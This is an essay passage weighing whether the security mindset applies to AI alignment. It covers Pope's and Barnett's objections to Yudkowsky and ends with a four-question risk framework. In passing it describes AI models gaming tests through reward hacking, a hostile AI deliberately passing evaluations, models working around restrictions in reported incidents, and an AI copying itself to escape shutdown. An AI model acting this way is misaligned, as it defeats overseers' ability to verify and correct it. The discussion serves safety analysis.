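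Courses offer a more direct test. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* describes an assignment in which 75 students each wrote a program to defend, then wrote attacks on the programs of everyone in the class. This measures what students can do, which is better than asking them what they think they learned. But all 75 were in a single class, so the effect of learning a mindset can't be separated from the effect of a few extra weeks of practice. *Adversarial Thinking* describes a shorter module, with five classes totaling a little over six hours, and reports how valuable the students thought it was.

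A reader of Schneier's post *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012) proposed asking 20 students who had done an exercise in thinking like an attacker, and 20 who had not, to build a secure system a year later, then comparing the results. The reader doubted that anyone would run this experiment or that it would find a difference. With only 20 students in each group, it would probably miss anything but a large effect. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the average trained student did better than about 81 percent of the untrained ones.

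The evidence does not settle whether some people have a special talent for security thinking, but much of the case for the security mindset does not depend on it. A file of hashed passwords is safer than a file of encrypted ones, whether its designer worked out the idea alone or learned it from a textbook. The sceptics also have a practical point, since many of the flaws in CISA's catalogue are of long-familiar types. A company that still makes these mistakes would gain more from ordinary paranoia than from looking for people with a rare talent.

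### Training is not an attacker

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the security mindset suits computer security but not giving an AI good values. His essay *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues that most subjects are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is unlike almost anything else. For example, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some AI models with little loss of performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

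His main argument is that a security product faces attackers who search for its weaknesses, but an AI training method does not. If a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will study it, and it will soon block almost none. Developers train AI models by *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to a model's numbers to improve its score. Gradient descent does not look for ways to defeat the developers' method, so a method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time should work just as well the next time.

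Pope accepts that some users will attack a released model by searching for prompts that make it misbehave, but he doesn't think good values require resistance to every such attack. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person do something terrible, and we don't conclude that nobody is decent. It matters more that decent people try to stay out of such situations, and he thinks an AI could do the same. He also thinks parenting advice based on the security mindset would be terrible.

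Pope is right that training is not an enemy, but it is a search, and as Yudkowsky emphasises, a search can find a gap without malice. If developers reward a model for passing tests, training will favour whatever passes them, including cheating that the tests fail to catch. Training is easier to deal with than a thief, because the gap stays where it is while the developers look for it, but harder than bad luck, because more training may make the cheating more common.

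Even if a method works 99 percent of the time, the risk adds up when many companies use it. If 100 companies each trained one powerful AI, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a hostile one, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one hostile AI. The 99 percent success rate would also be hard to verify. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 successes in a row to establish it with 95 percent confidence. A hostile AI that understood the test would have a reason to pass it, so some of those apparent successes might be failures.

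Pope anticipates part of this reply. He agrees that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, but points out that an AI nobody has built yet can't interfere with today's research. He and Yudkowsky both want developers to concentrate on never creating a hostile AI, but they disagree about how hard that is. As for parenting, people who childproof a kitchen think a little like security professionals, but locking up the bleach only protects a child and doesn't teach them any values.

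Barnett and colleagues took up the argument two years later. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers will get only one try, because they have to test their methods on an AI too weak to kill everyone and then rely on those methods with an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break between the two. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position while developers find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

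They also argue that when AI systems misbehave, they do so in recognisably human ways. One reader replied that this is not very reassuring, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too.

A gradual approach helps only if the problems of weaker systems are visible and resemble those of stronger ones. The incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 partly support both sides. Models worked around restrictions, as Yudkowsky worries they will, but Anthropic found out, judged the harm to be minimal and changed how it runs its tests, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

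### Four questions

These objections suggest four questions for deciding how much of the security mindset a situation calls for. Is someone searching for a way in? Can they try repeatedly? Would one successful attack do irreversible harm? Can the defender learn from failures?

If nobody is searching for an attack, ordinary caution is usually enough. If somebody is searching, but the defender can tolerate each successful attack and learn from it, it makes sense to block the known attacks and fix other weaknesses as they appear. The case for relying on as few assumptions as possible is strongest when an adversary can keep trying and a single success would be permanent.

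| | Home burglary | Payment firm | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is someone searching? | Yes, but often for any easy house | Yes, all the time | Some users are, and the AI itself may be |
| Can they try repeatedly? | A few times, at the risk of arrest | Thousands of times a day | Yes, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Would one success be irreversible? | Rarely | Not for one payment, but perhaps for the reserves | Possibly, and for everyone |
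| Can the defender learn from failures? | Yes, including from the neighbours' | Yes, often within days | Only from those that people notice and survive |

Good locks and insurance are usually enough to protect a house, because many burglars will move on to an easier one and the insurer can replace a stolen television. The insurer can't replace a grandmother's ring, so the ring belongs in a vault. An owner whose ex-partner has threatened violence would need more protection, because the ex-partner wants to get into that particular house and insurance can't undo an injury.

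The payment firm should divide its defences in the same way. It can handle card fraud with light checks and constant measurement. It should protect the reserves with the stricter defences, such as limits on how much any one person can move and a delay before large transfers.

The AI is the hardest case because people disagree about the first question. Pope thinks a well-trained AI would never start searching. But a developer doesn't have to be sure that an AI is hostile to take precautions, just as the homeowner doesn't have to expect a burglary. A 5 percent chance of hostility would justify a great deal of effort if the harm could be permanent. It would not justify every precaution, because delaying an AI that would have helped cure a disease also harms people. As Schneier warns, one can imagine a worst case for waiting too.

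The answers also change as the AI becomes more capable. As long as its owners can switch it off and undo what it has done, they can treat many of its failures the way a payment firm treats fraud. They should ask the third question again before giving it a new ability, because they may no longer be able to switch off a model that can copy itself to other companies' computers.
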